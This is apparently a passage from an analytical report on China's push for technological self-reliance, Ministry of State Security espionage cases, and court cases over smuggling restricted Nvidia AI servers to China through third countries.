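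Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, pieced together more of the commission's routine from ministry notices and local news reports. The commission seems to meet about every three months. Ministries report to its office twice a year on their science projects, and the office reviews the key research programme with the finance ministry. The office approved a laboratory in Xinjiang for extracting oil from very deep rock. The commission itself approved a national project on deep mining and chose which cities should become innovation centres.

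Much else about the commission is secret. When the party announced it, Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* presumed that Xi would lead it. According to Zheng (2024), in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, the public learned that Ding was in charge more than a year later, in June 2024, when Xinhua gave his title in a report on a conference. Ding trained as an engineer and spent nearly two decades in materials research and science administration. The party has not published a full list of members, and outsiders know of some only because their ministries mentioned their membership. The commission's plans and budget are not public either, according to Anadolu Ajansı.

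An analyst pointed out in South China Morning Post's *Mystery around China's new science and tech body a sign of secrecy* that secrecy has limits, because minutes are much easier to hide than the activities of thousands of researchers, universities and investors. Still, as of September 2024 Goodrich had found almost no public references linking the commission to semiconductors or AI. He thought it was almost certainly working on both in private, which is likely given its mandate, but the decisions he could document were mostly about drilling, mining and regional development. Ding has since shown more public interest in computing. In May 2026 he inspected energy and computing facilities in and around Beijing and called computing power an important measure of a country's overall strength, according to a Xinhua report cited by 陳.

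The commission's published powers do not include intelligence work. Its office circulates reports on scientific developments abroad to members and ministries. The MSS would be an obvious contributor, but no public document shows that it contributes or that Chen is a member of the commission. Chen may not have needed an order from the commission, since Xi addresses his demands to the whole party. Goodrich found that provincial science commissions quoted Xi's slogans and made bottleneck technologies their main priority.

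MacroPolo judged the commission stronger than the bodies it replaced but doubted that all the ministries, provinces and companies involved would faithfully do what it wants. A provincial government, for example, may care more about having a chip factory than about whether the country needs it.

### State money for chipmaking

The best-known source of money is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The government set it up in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, added a second fund of about 204 billion in 2019, and registered a third in May 2024 with 344 billion, or roughly $47 billion. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in the third fund, and the six biggest state banks also invested.

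The Big Fund buys shares in companies that make chips, chipmaking machines and materials. Unlike grants, these investments can earn a return and give the state a say as an owner. They also attract other money, because banks and city governments are more willing to back firms that the central government has chosen. The three sums understate total support because they exclude local funds, tax breaks and cheap loans, which nobody outside the government can add up with much confidence.

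In March 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's central planning agency, announced a further "guidance fund" of 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion), The Wire China reported. The state provides part of the money in such a fund and tries to attract other investors for the rest. This one covers new technologies in general, not just chips.

Money has not been enough to secure core chip technologies. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the Big Fund's president and several managers of the company that ran its investments. Chinese factories also cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. A new fund can pay for more factories with older machines, but developing a domestic replacement for ASML's most advanced machines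 will take years of engineering.

### Did the American controls cause the campaign?

Xi's campaign was already nine years old in October 2022, so that month's controls cannot have started it. By then Xi had given the speeches of 2013, 2016 and 2018, and the Big Fund had raised money twice. In May 2021 he asked scientists for core-technology breakthroughs and more self-reliance, according to China Daily's *Scientists hail Xi's speech on innovation*. In December 2021 China's legislature revised the Science and Technology Progress Law. Article 2 of the revision describes self-reliance in science and technology as strategic support for national development, and Article 4 calls for the new whole-nation system.

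Xi had identified the problem the commission was meant to solve long before it was created in March 2023. According to the 2023 compilation, he complained at a Politburo study session on 30 September 2013 that China's research plans, funding and management were scattered. He made the same complaint in May 2018. This supports Xue's domestic explanation for the reform and suggests that Beijing would have wanted a similar body even without restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales.

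Someone who believes that controls drove the campaign can reasonably argue that it grew in response to a series of American restrictions that began years before October 2022. In March 2013, Xi gave foreign reluctance to sell technology as a reason for self-reliance. The United States blocked Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers in 2015, banned sales to ZTE in 2018, and cut the telecoms company Huawei off from most advanced chips in 2019 and 2020.

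State Councillor Xiao Jie also linked the 2023 reorganisation to foreign pressure when he presented it to the legislature, five months after the October controls. According to Xinhua's *China to restructure ministry in sci-tech self-reliance drive* (2023), he said that China had to improve how it managed science in the face of international competition and "external containment and suppression". This is not conclusive, because officials who are taking power away from ministries have a good reason to point to a foreign threat, but it is the government's own explanation and it fits the timing. Goodrich wrote that the commission was widely seen as a response to rising tension with the United States. In June 2024, Xi (2024), in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, again called for more self-sufficiency, with relations between China and other powers growing more complex.

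The state's chip funding is consistent with both accounts. The third Big Fund is about as large as the first two combined, which suggests that the controls made Beijing willing to spend more. But the government had raised the first two in 2014 and 2019, so the third, in 2024, came after the same five-year interval. Without the controls, the government would probably still have raised a third fund, though perhaps a smaller one.

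The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than they changed Xi's mind. He was complaining as early as March 2013 that home-grown technology went unused. Before the controls, an AI company in Beijing or Hangzhou could order Nvidia chips that were faster than Chinese ones and came with better software. Buying Chinese chips to please the government would have put it behind its competitors. Once Washington could stop deliveries at short notice, a company had a commercial reason to test Chinese chips and help fix their faults. Shortly after the ZTE ban, Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, reportedly said that a real company is one that has mastered core technologies. He was speaking at a government-backed summit, so the remark is limited evidence of his own views, but the executives there had just seen what happened to ZTE.

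On this evidence, Xi wanted self-reliance before the 2022 controls and would have pursued it without them, but the controls made it more urgent and gave companies a reason to cooperate. It is impossible to measure how much the controls sped up the campaign, because there is no China without them to use as a comparison. If the United States lifted the controls and Chinese firms could buy any chip openly, they would have little reason to smuggle, but the MSS would still have reason to collect secrets about how foreign companies design and make chips.

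### Why self-reliance can require foreign chips

China's government wants to stop depending on foreign chips while also using its spies to obtain more of them. Xi addressed a similar tension in 2016. He rejected as too absolute both the view that China should cut itself off from foreign technology and start afresh, and the view that it could catch up only by standing on the shoulders of giants. He said officials should work out which technologies China could import as long as they were "secure and controllable", which it could import, "digest" and improve, which it could develop with foreigners, and which it had to develop alone. In May 2018, with the ZTE ban still in force, he repeated that China could not innovate behind closed doors.

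AI chips do not fit neatly into this scheme. The ability to design and manufacture them clearly belongs among the things that China must develop alone, but the chips are also tools for building AI models. A factory that might produce good enough chips in 2030 does not help a company that wants to train a large model in 2027. If the company waits, China becomes more self-reliant in chips but falls behind in AI, and Xi wants to lead in both. Ding's remark about computing power also supports obtaining foreign chips, because an Nvidia processor adds to the national total just as a Huawei one does. Chinese engineers can also take a foreign chip apart, or run the same program on it and on a Chinese chip, to learn where the Chinese one falls short.

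The argument against foreign chips also comes from Xi. In 2016 he said that new Chinese products would naturally have problems, and that makers could fix them only if people used the products. When a Chinese company buys from Nvidia instead of Huawei, Huawei loses revenue and the fault reports that would help it improve. This helps explain why Beijing has discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips, especially the weaker ones. The government could, without contradiction, keep out foreign chips that Chinese ones can replace and still want the ones they cannot replace for the hardest training runs.

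Washington restricts most of the chips in that second group. Xi's published speeches do not call for smuggling, and when he talked in 2016 about importing and digesting foreign technology, Chinese companies could do most of that through ordinary trade. But if Xi has told an official to raise computing power quickly and the official cannot buy the chips legally, he or she has an obvious motive to get them some other way. A smuggled server can train models for several years, though it does little to help China manufacture a replacement.

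## How the ministry gathers foreign technology

China's leaders founded the MSS mainly to catch foreign spies as the country was opening up to foreign trade. In its early years, the ministry staffed its provincial bureaus largely with former police officers, while military agencies did most of the spying abroad. It has kept its domestic focus ever since, according to *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens 2025), although many foreigners know it mainly for hacking.

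### From political security to technology

Technology became part of the ministry's work as Xi widened the official meaning of security. In 2014 he introduced the "comprehensive national security concept", which treats threats inside and outside China as connected. *Safeguard Technological Security* (2022), an official study guide from the Office of the Central National Security Commission, applies the concept to technology. If dependence on a foreign supplier is a security problem, the ministry has a reason to work on it.

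Xi did not fully trust the ministry at first. Shortly before he took power, the authorities had reportedly broken up a network of American informants, some of them inside the MSS. The ministry was also rumoured to be under the influence of Zhou Yongkang, a former security chief whom Xi later had prosecuted. Xi purged the ministry and then changed who controls its local offices. Until 2016, a provincial or city bureau answered both to the ministry and to local party leaders, who decided its staff numbers and most of its budget. Reforms in 2016 and 2017 gave the ministry's own hierarchy the power to appoint and oversee local officials. The analyst Edward Schwarck, whom Greitens quotes, called this the most important development in China's civilian intelligence system since 1983.

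The reforms probably affected which technology the bureaus look for. A bureau that relied on provincial funding had a reason to help local companies, but its officers now have more reason to collect what Beijing wants.

Chen Yixin came to the MSS from party posts rather than the intelligence services. He was born in Zhejiang province in 1959, took a degree in physics, and worked as a senior aide to Xi when Xi ran the province between 2002 and 2007. Chen later led the party in several cities, including Wuhan, and in 2018 became secretary-general of the party commission that supervises the police, courts and security agencies. There he ran a loyalty campaign that covered the MSS, two years before he became its minister. His career has depended on Xi, so he has a strong incentive to make the ministry useful to Xi's campaign for core technologies.

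### What Chen ordered and what he only announced

In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* (2024), Chen called for more technological self-reliance and better tools against sanctions. In September 2025, he wrote in a magazine run by China's internet regulator that certain countries were suppressing the Chinese cyber technology industry. Jiang (2025) reports in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* that Chen called this suppression the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity.

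Chen (2025) returned to the subject on 8 December 2025 in Study Times, a party newspaper, in an article he presented as a response to the party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan. According to StratNews Global's *China’s Intelligence Chief Outlines Hardline Five-Year Security Plan*, he warned of attempts to cut China off from advanced technology and disrupt its supply chains, and said that securing key technologies would become a core security priority. He also wanted intelligence networks stationed abroad, though their stated purpose was to protect Chinese citizens, companies and infrastructure. The article focused mainly on Taiwan. Jabin Jacob, a China specialist quoted by StratNews Global, thought it contained few new ideas and mattered because it set out the party's existing ones clearly.

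In the December article Chen gave the ministry five "struggles", which Chinascope's *China's Security Chief* lists as those against subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism and espionage. His Qiushi article of 15 April 2026, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026), added a sixth, against blockades. If the officials behind the November report are right that the chip effort began by November 2024, this article appeared at least 17 months later and cannot have launched it. The publication date means little, because 15 April is China's National Security Education Day and Chen usually has an article in Qiushi then.

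The Chinese text, reprinted in full by 华中科技大学党委宣传部 (2026), the party propaganda office of a university in Wuhan, covers the struggle against blockades in one long sentence at the end of the second of its three parts. The sentence begins with AI research, industry and applications, then calls for breakthroughs in "chokehold" technologies and more original research. These are jobs for laboratories and companies. Chen's later items are closer to ordinary security work: assessing the risks of new technologies, giving special protection to China's most important ones, and preventing foreigners from stealing them.

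The sentence requires these things without naming who must do them. Chen is more specific about the ministry in the third part, where he lists eight "projects" for it. One is to use AI in security work, another is to build a system for protecting Chinese interests overseas, and a third includes five-year plans for the security agencies' key areas. None of the eight is an instruction to officers to obtain foreign chips. If the ministry has written orders to do so, they are more likely to be in the internal plans than in a magazine article.

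Chen calls for original research and then immediately repeats Xi's line from 2018 about technologies that China cannot get by requesting, buying or begging. Someone who already suspects the ministry of smuggling might read the line as a hint at stealing, but in this context it seems to be an argument for China to develop the technologies itself.

The April article does not mention smuggling, and neither do the published summaries of the December one. They would leave it out whether or not the ministry smuggles. Chen was writing for party members and knew foreign governments would read him too. An admission would have given Washington grounds for sanctions and contradicted Beijing's claim that Americans invent spy stories. Beijing also regards the American controls as illegitimate, so a Chinese official who approved of evading them would be unlikely to call it smuggling.

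The Chinese text of Chen's article does not contain the phrase "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for American laws that apply abroad, although SinoInsider's critical analysis, *Chen Yixin’s Qiushi piece on ‘enhancing natsec capabilities’* (2026), says he called for resisting it. The phrase would have been close to a direct reference to export controls. SinoInsider more accurately points out that Chen wants the ministry to "shape" security as well as defend it, which could justify a larger role in the economy.

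Chen ranks political security first among the six tasks and the struggle against blockades last, though the latter is one of the few subjects he discusses in technical detail. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) also lists the technology contest last among his six threats. That order fits the ministry's long-standing focus on threats to party rule.

### Provincial bureaus and hired hackers

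American prosecutors have traced many operations to the MSS's local offices. The Jiangsu bureau pursued aerospace technology. In a 2021 indictment described in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study of Chinese economic espionage by the Washington think tank ITIF, prosecutors alleged that the Hainan bureau ran a hacking campaign from 2011 to 2018 against targets that included American defence contractors, an airline and an aircraft servicing company. The Hainan officers allegedly used a front company, registered website names that closely resembled those of real firms, and sent emails with malicious links under invented identities.

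They also needed staff, and the indictment describes university employees and professors who helped them find hackers, and linguists who could read the stolen material. Stolen engineering files are of little use until someone can understand them, which is one reason universities appear so often in these cases.

The bureaus also hire private companies. In July 2025 Italian police, at the United States' request, arrested Xu Zewei, whom American prosecutors accuse of hacking for the Shanghai bureau while he worked for the company Shanghai Powerock. The best-documented contractor is i-Soon, also of Shanghai, because someone leaked its internal files in February 2024. A year later the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. According to the department, i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police, and billed between about $10,000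 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

The department said that i-Soon sometimes hacked on request and sometimes on its own initiative, hoping to sell the results to a bureau. The MSS can therefore benefit from a theft that no officer ordered, which makes it harder to tell what the ministry directs. The same could happen with chips if a trader brought in servers and then looked for an official customer.

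Contractors supply tools as well as stolen data. A 2023 New York Times investigation based on internal memos, carried by The Japan Times, reported that Chinese spies had asked technology companies for an AI program to profile foreign diplomats, officers and spies in Beijing's embassy district. The program was supposed to combine camera footage, phone data and number plates to help the Chinese spies choose targets and find their weaknesses. According to ITIF, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the MSS also collects information about software flaws from private companies and almost certainly assesses whether it can use them for attacks.

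A 2017 law requires all Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work, which makes it difficult for a company in China to refuse a request from the MSS. The law is not evidence that the ministry has made such a request, so a Chinese chip distributor should not count as an arm of the ministry just because it could be forced to help.

### Covers and unwitting sources

An MSS officer approaching a foreign engineer is more likely to present himself as an academic, a consultant or an official of a science association than to give his real title, which would frighten most engineers off. He is likely to begin with a request that sounds harmless, such as an invitation to lecture on published research. He might then ask for an opinion on a technical problem, and later for a document. Agreeing to each request makes the next one more awkward to refuse, particularly once the engineer has been paid.

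Some sources never learn who the customer is. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent for Chinese intelligence. He had set up a fake consulting firm, received more than 400 CVs through its job advertisements, and paid Americans to write reports he said were for clients in Asia. American court papers did not establish that his handlers belonged to the MSS. The method fits Joske's description of the ministry, but other Chinese services use it too.

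Funding research can do the same on a larger scale. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, revealed that a China-linked research institution had paid for academic work in Britain on AI and cybersecurity and passed the findings to Chinese intelligence agencies, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). MI5 suggested that more than 100 researchers might have contributed without knowing it.

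### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

The clearest public example of an MSS officer at work is Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the Jiangsu bureau. He joined the ministry in 2003. From at least December 2013 he used false names to cultivate experts at foreign aviation companies, usually by inviting them to China to speak at a university and paying their expenses. While the guests were at dinner, his colleagues sometimes copied the contents of computers left in the hotel rooms, according to the Justice Department.

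One of Xu's targets was GE Aviation, an American engine maker based near Cincinnati. GE had learned to make the fan blades at the front of a jet engine, and the case around them, from carbon-fibre composites. These are lighter than metal, so the engine burns less fuel, but the case must be strong enough to contain a blade that breaks off at full speed. No competitor had managed to copy GE's design.

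In March 2017 an official at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics contacted a GE engineer who worked with composites and invited him to give a talk, with no mention of intelligence. The engineer spoke there on 2 June. Xu introduced himself as Qu Hui, from the Jiangsu Science and Technology Promotion Association, gave him $3,500 and covered his travel.

The FBI found out about the trip and confronted the engineer that autumn. He agreed to cooperate, and from then on FBI agents and GE controlled what he sent to Xu. In January 2018 Xu asked for information about system specifications and the design process. The engineer emailed him a two-page GE document with a warning that its contents were proprietary. Despite the warning, Xu sent more technical questions, asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, and asked whether they could copy its contents to a portable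 drive when they met.

GE had prepared the list that Xu received. He arranged to meet the engineer during a business trip to Europe and flew to Belgium, where police arrested him on 1 April 2018. Belgium extradited him that October, making him the first Chinese intelligence officer brought to the United States to stand trial.

It is normally hard to prove who a spy works for, but Xu kept records on his phones, and FBI agents also recovered online backups of the phones. Prosecutors could show the jury his messages with colleagues, documents about his job, and the emails to the engineer. They also used evidence about other targets, including a French engine maker, to show that the approach to GE was part of a routine.

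On 5 November 2021 the jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison on 16 November 2022. President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange with China.

Xu was convicted of conspiracy and attempt, so prosecutors did not have to show that China obtained GE's fan technology. The trial established that an officer of a provincial bureau tried to steal a specific industrial design, using a university and a science association as cover. The MSS could use the same methods to target an engineer at a chip company. The Xu case does not show that the ministry can move thousands of servers across borders, which is a different kind of job.

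### What chip intelligence is worth to a buyer

Advance knowledge of new export controls can be very valuable. Suppose a Chinese company plans to spend $1 billion on chips over the next year and learns that those chips will require a licence in two months. It can order them all immediately, and even if the supplier delivers only half in time, the company has $500 million worth of chips it might never have received otherwise. If it knew the exact performance threshold, it could also avoid stockpiling chips that will remain legal.

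Chinese firms have bought ahead of export controls using public information alone. In 2024 they stockpiled high-bandwidth memory from Samsung after news reports that controls were coming. China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 46% in the third quarter of 2023, as Dutch export limits were coming into force. To be useful, spies would have to find out something that wasn't public, such as the threshold in a draft rule or the exceptions officials were considering.

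In May and June 2023, a few months before the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules, hackers read the email of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary. A US government review board linked the hackers to China but did not publicly connect them to the MSS, and there is no public evidence that they found a draft of the rules. In January 2025, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker it described as affiliated with the MSS, over a break-in at the Treasury itself. The intruders had reportedly reached the office that administers sanctions.

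Knowing who the suppliers are also helps China prepare for export controls. A chip factory depends on hundreds of specialised chemicals, parts and machines, many of them made by only one or two companies. If Chinese planners know which Japanese firm makes a particular valve, and how many spares a Chinese factory has, they can stockpile the valve or pay a domestic firm to develop a substitute before the United States and Japan restrict its export.

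In 2025 the American security company Proofpoint described hacking attempts against Taiwan's chip industry that seem to have had a purpose like this. One group posed as graduate students looking for jobs. Another pretended to represent an investment firm and wrote to financial analysts who follow Taiwanese chip companies. These analysts know a lot about which companies supply which, though they may know little about making chips. Proofpoint judged that the groups were working in China's interest but did not attribute them to the MSS.

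### Chip espionage cases

Most people convicted of stealing chip secrets for Chinese companies or institutions worked for the victim. In the main cases against employees, prosecutors have not publicly shown that the MSS directed the theft.

One of the largest cases of chip technology theft began in Taiwan in 2016, when an engineer left the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, with hundreds of confidential files. He joined UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that was developing memory chips for Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Prosecutors also charged Jinhua with economic espionage, but a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it in February 2024. The case shows how a state-backed company could benefit from stolen technology, but prosecutors did not prove that an intelligence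 service was behind the theft.

Taiwanese investigators have often accused Chinese firms of disguising who they are. In March 2025 they said that 11 Chinese companies had illegally recruited Taiwanese engineers, and that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had done so through a company in Samoa. The MSS uses the same kind of business cover, but a company that wants to hire engineers has its own reason to use one. Chinese firms are not the only suspects. In August 2025 prosecutors charged people over secrets from TSMC's most advanced process, and the alleged beneficiary was the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron.

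In South Korea, a court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison in February 2025 for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese competitor. In December prosecutors charged ten more people over leaks to the same company. One had allegedly copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which leaves no trace on a company's computers. The prosecutors described money and job offers from a commercial rival, and no link to the MSS has been made public. South Korean law may partly explain this, since the espionage offence at the time covered only spying for an "enemy state", in practice North Korea. Prosecutors in chip cases used laws on trade secrets and industrial technology, under which they had little need to look for a foreign intelligence officer.

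Two Dutch cases are even less conclusive, because neither has led to a public finding against the MSS. ASML disclosed in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken confidential data, and the newspaper NRC reported that he had gone to work for Huawei. NRC also reported that hackers linked to China had been inside the network of the chipmaker NXP from late 2017 until early 2020. In July 2025, a Dutch court sentenced a former ASML engineer to three years in prison, but he had passed chip technology to Russia.

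American law has a separate crime of economic espionage. Prosecutors must show that the defendant stole a trade secret intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. A public university can be such a body, so a conviction does not mean that a spy agency was involved.

Hao Zhang and Wei Pang earned doctorates at the University of Southern California. Pang then worked for Avago, which made filters that separate radio signals in phones, and Zhang worked for another American chip company. They used their employers' designs to set up a business with Tianjin University. In 2020, a judge convicted Zhang of economic espionage for the university's benefit and sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

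Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took secrets that matter more directly to AI, including the designs of Google's own AI chips, the machines that use them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. He copied more than a thousand files to a personal account while he was in contact with Chinese technology companies, and he founded one himself. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Prosecutors used his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai as evidence that he meant to benefit China, but they did not show that the MSS had recruited him.

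The closest thing to an official link between the ministry and chip secrets is a December 2018 indictment, in which the United States charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong with hacking into dozens of companies between 2006 and 2018. Prosecutors said the two men worked with the MSS's Tianjin bureau, and listed computer processor technology among the affected industries, along with aviation, satellites, pharmaceuticals and many others. The case suggests that the ministry's hackers were interested in chips long before the export controls, but neither man has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

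These cases show that Chinese companies can obtain a great deal of chip technology without the ministry's help, by offering engineers more money. They do not rule out ministry involvement in the chip industry, because most of them came to light when an employer noticed missing files or a competitor's suspiciously fast progress, and a careful intelligence officer would try to avoid both.

### The American warning of November 2026

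On 14 November 2026, about a week before the November report, The Korea Daily described growing alarm in Washington about Chinese espionage. Drawing on The Wall Street Journal and CNN, it wrote that US authorities believed Beijing had mobilised government agencies, private companies and ordinary citizens to steal AI and semiconductor technology, supposedly by methods ranging from seduction to investment and hacking. The article does not name an official document, so it is better evidence of what American officials were telling reporters than of a formal assessment by the intelligence agencies.

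Its examples vary in how directly they involve the MSS. In the most directly connected case, a man living in Oregon and his handler acted on the ministry's instructions to photograph a naval base and find potential sources in the US Navy, but this had nothing to do with chips. Another is Ding, whose known contacts were with companies. A third is an accusation by the AI company Anthropic that three Chinese firms sent its Claude model over 16 million queries to train their own models. This may be a serious loss for Anthropic, but AI companies have an obvious commercial motive to do it.

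Estimates of the ministry's size are also uncertain. The Korea Daily cites a European intelligence agency's estimate that the MSS, the police ministry and military intelligence together use about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. The historian Calder Walton, whom Greitens quotes, gives 800,000 for the MSS alone, citing an anonymous FBI official. Unless the two estimates count different kinds of people, they cannot both be right. Neither includes a figure for staff who work on technology, and many of the ministry's employees presumably watch people inside China.

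As FBI director, Christopher Wray said that China's state-backed hackers outnumbered the FBI's own cyber staff by at least 50 to one. The Korea Daily reports the FBI estimate as a comparison with the entire American cybersecurity workforce, which would mean tens of millions of hackers.

### The ministry's warnings about foreign spies

The MSS issues similar warnings to the Chinese public. It opened an account on the social media platform WeChat on 31 July 2023, as a broader Counter-Espionage Law came into force. In its first post, the ministry called on the whole of society to help catch spies, and in a later one it told readers that "The Bourne Supremacy is all around us". It has since published cases of foreign spying, warned about foreign consultancies, and launched a comic series for young people.

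Some of the warnings are about chips. On 23 April 2026, eight days after Chen's Qiushi article, the ministry publicised several leaks from industrial supply chains, including some by insiders who had passed on semiconductor technology, according to Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain risks* (2026). In another case, a foreign metals company had used one of its Chinese employees. The ministry offers little evidence that outsiders could check, but foreign agencies have good reason to want to know how much progress Chinese chipmakers have made.

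The campaign also makes it harder to find out where restricted chips end up. A foreign manufacturer that wants to check a Chinese customer may need to hire local investigators, look up company records and ask who really owns a data centre. Under the revised law, the authorities can more easily treat such work as spying. Greitens notes that the authorities detained employees of several foreign firms and restricted access to business data around the time they introduced the revised law. The ministry's ordinary counter-espionage work would give chip smugglers some protection even if the ministry had no part in the smuggling.

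## How restricted chips reach China

In the largest smuggling cases, a trader orders servers in the name of a company in a third country, usually in Southeast Asia, and then sends them on to China. Chinese universities, laboratories and military units also buy restricted chips within China, often from little-known dealers, and it is usually unclear how the dealers got them. Some of these chips probably came in through the big smuggling networks, but nobody has traced enough of them to say how many. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which doesn't require moving any hardware into China.

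### The route through a third country

For most of the time since October 2022, shipping H100 servers to Shenzhen has required a licence that BIS would almost certainly have refused. A company in Malaysia or Thailand with no Chinese parent could usually order the same servers without a licence. A smuggler therefore needs a company in such a country to act as the buyer, and papers that name it as the end user.

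*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes the case against Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company EarthMade Computer. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui bought restricted servers through EarthMade, submitted false documents about their destination and users, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In one transaction he ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. Shipping companies are normally paid to move other people's goods, so payments this large suggest the money came from someone else. Federal agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026 on charges of conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

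The front company can also be in the United States, where a seller has less reason to ask about exports. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors accused Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li of using a fake property company in Tampa as cover. Prosecutors said 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, reached China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two later attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s.

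Smugglers sometimes use several routes at once. On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over servers containing the B300, a recent Blackwell chip. According to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 of the servers reached mainland China, 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Some defendants had set up the Japanese company involved, and some had allegedly created fake websites.

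The accused included a manager at Nvidia and two people from Super Micro Computer, a large Californian maker of AI servers. Company staff are supposed to visit any customer who orders more than eight high-end servers. That check offers little protection if the person who approves the release is part of the scheme, as prosecutors say the Nvidia manager was. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities. Super Micro said its own cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

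### The New York server case

The most detailed public account of a smuggling route comes from a case against three men that federal prosecutors in New York announced on 19 March 2026, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not name Super Micro, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns people who worked for it.

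According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. To get the orders approved within Super Micro, they and the executives prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user.

Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, which had a logistics firm repackage them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide this from Super Micro's compliance staff. Nobody involved had a licence to send the servers to China.

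Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors' most specific claim about deliveries is that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Much of the rest may have gone there too, since they describe Company-1 as a "pass-through", but they gave no figure for it in their announcement. News reports nonetheless often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods.

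At the price in the Lui case, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers. The number could be lower, because some of the servers in the New York case contained B200s, which are newer and more expensive than H100s. The rush may have been an attempt to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, which from 15 May 2025 would have limited what a Southeast Asian company could buy. A smuggler planning shipments in April could not have counted on the Commerce Department dropping the rule.

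Company-1's growing orders worried Super Micro's compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and began audits. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which is based on the indictment, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases. Without the leases, an auditor might have noticed that Company-1 had too little data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

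To deceive auditors, the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working copies of Super Micro's servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. They allegedly used some of these dummies at a rented warehouse for a Super Micro audit in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China.

That December, the US Commerce Department sent an officer to make its own inspection. Beforehand, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded their work. Sun then made false statements to the officer, according to the indictment as described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

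This kind of inspection is easy to fool because the inspector mostly checks labels. Counting boxes and comparing serial numbers can confirm that the warehouse holds the right number of objects. The inspector would have to open some of them or switch them on to find out whether they are working servers.

### Which charges are proved

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. He admitted to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the government, and to a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. His plea does not prove the charges against Liaw or Chang, and no jury has tested the figures of $2.5 billion and $510 million.

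Liaw has pleaded not guilty. In *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, Patel (2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Sun could become a witness against Liaw, as defendants who make plea deals often do. Chang is a fugitive. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling and fraud conspiracy charges carry up to five years each.

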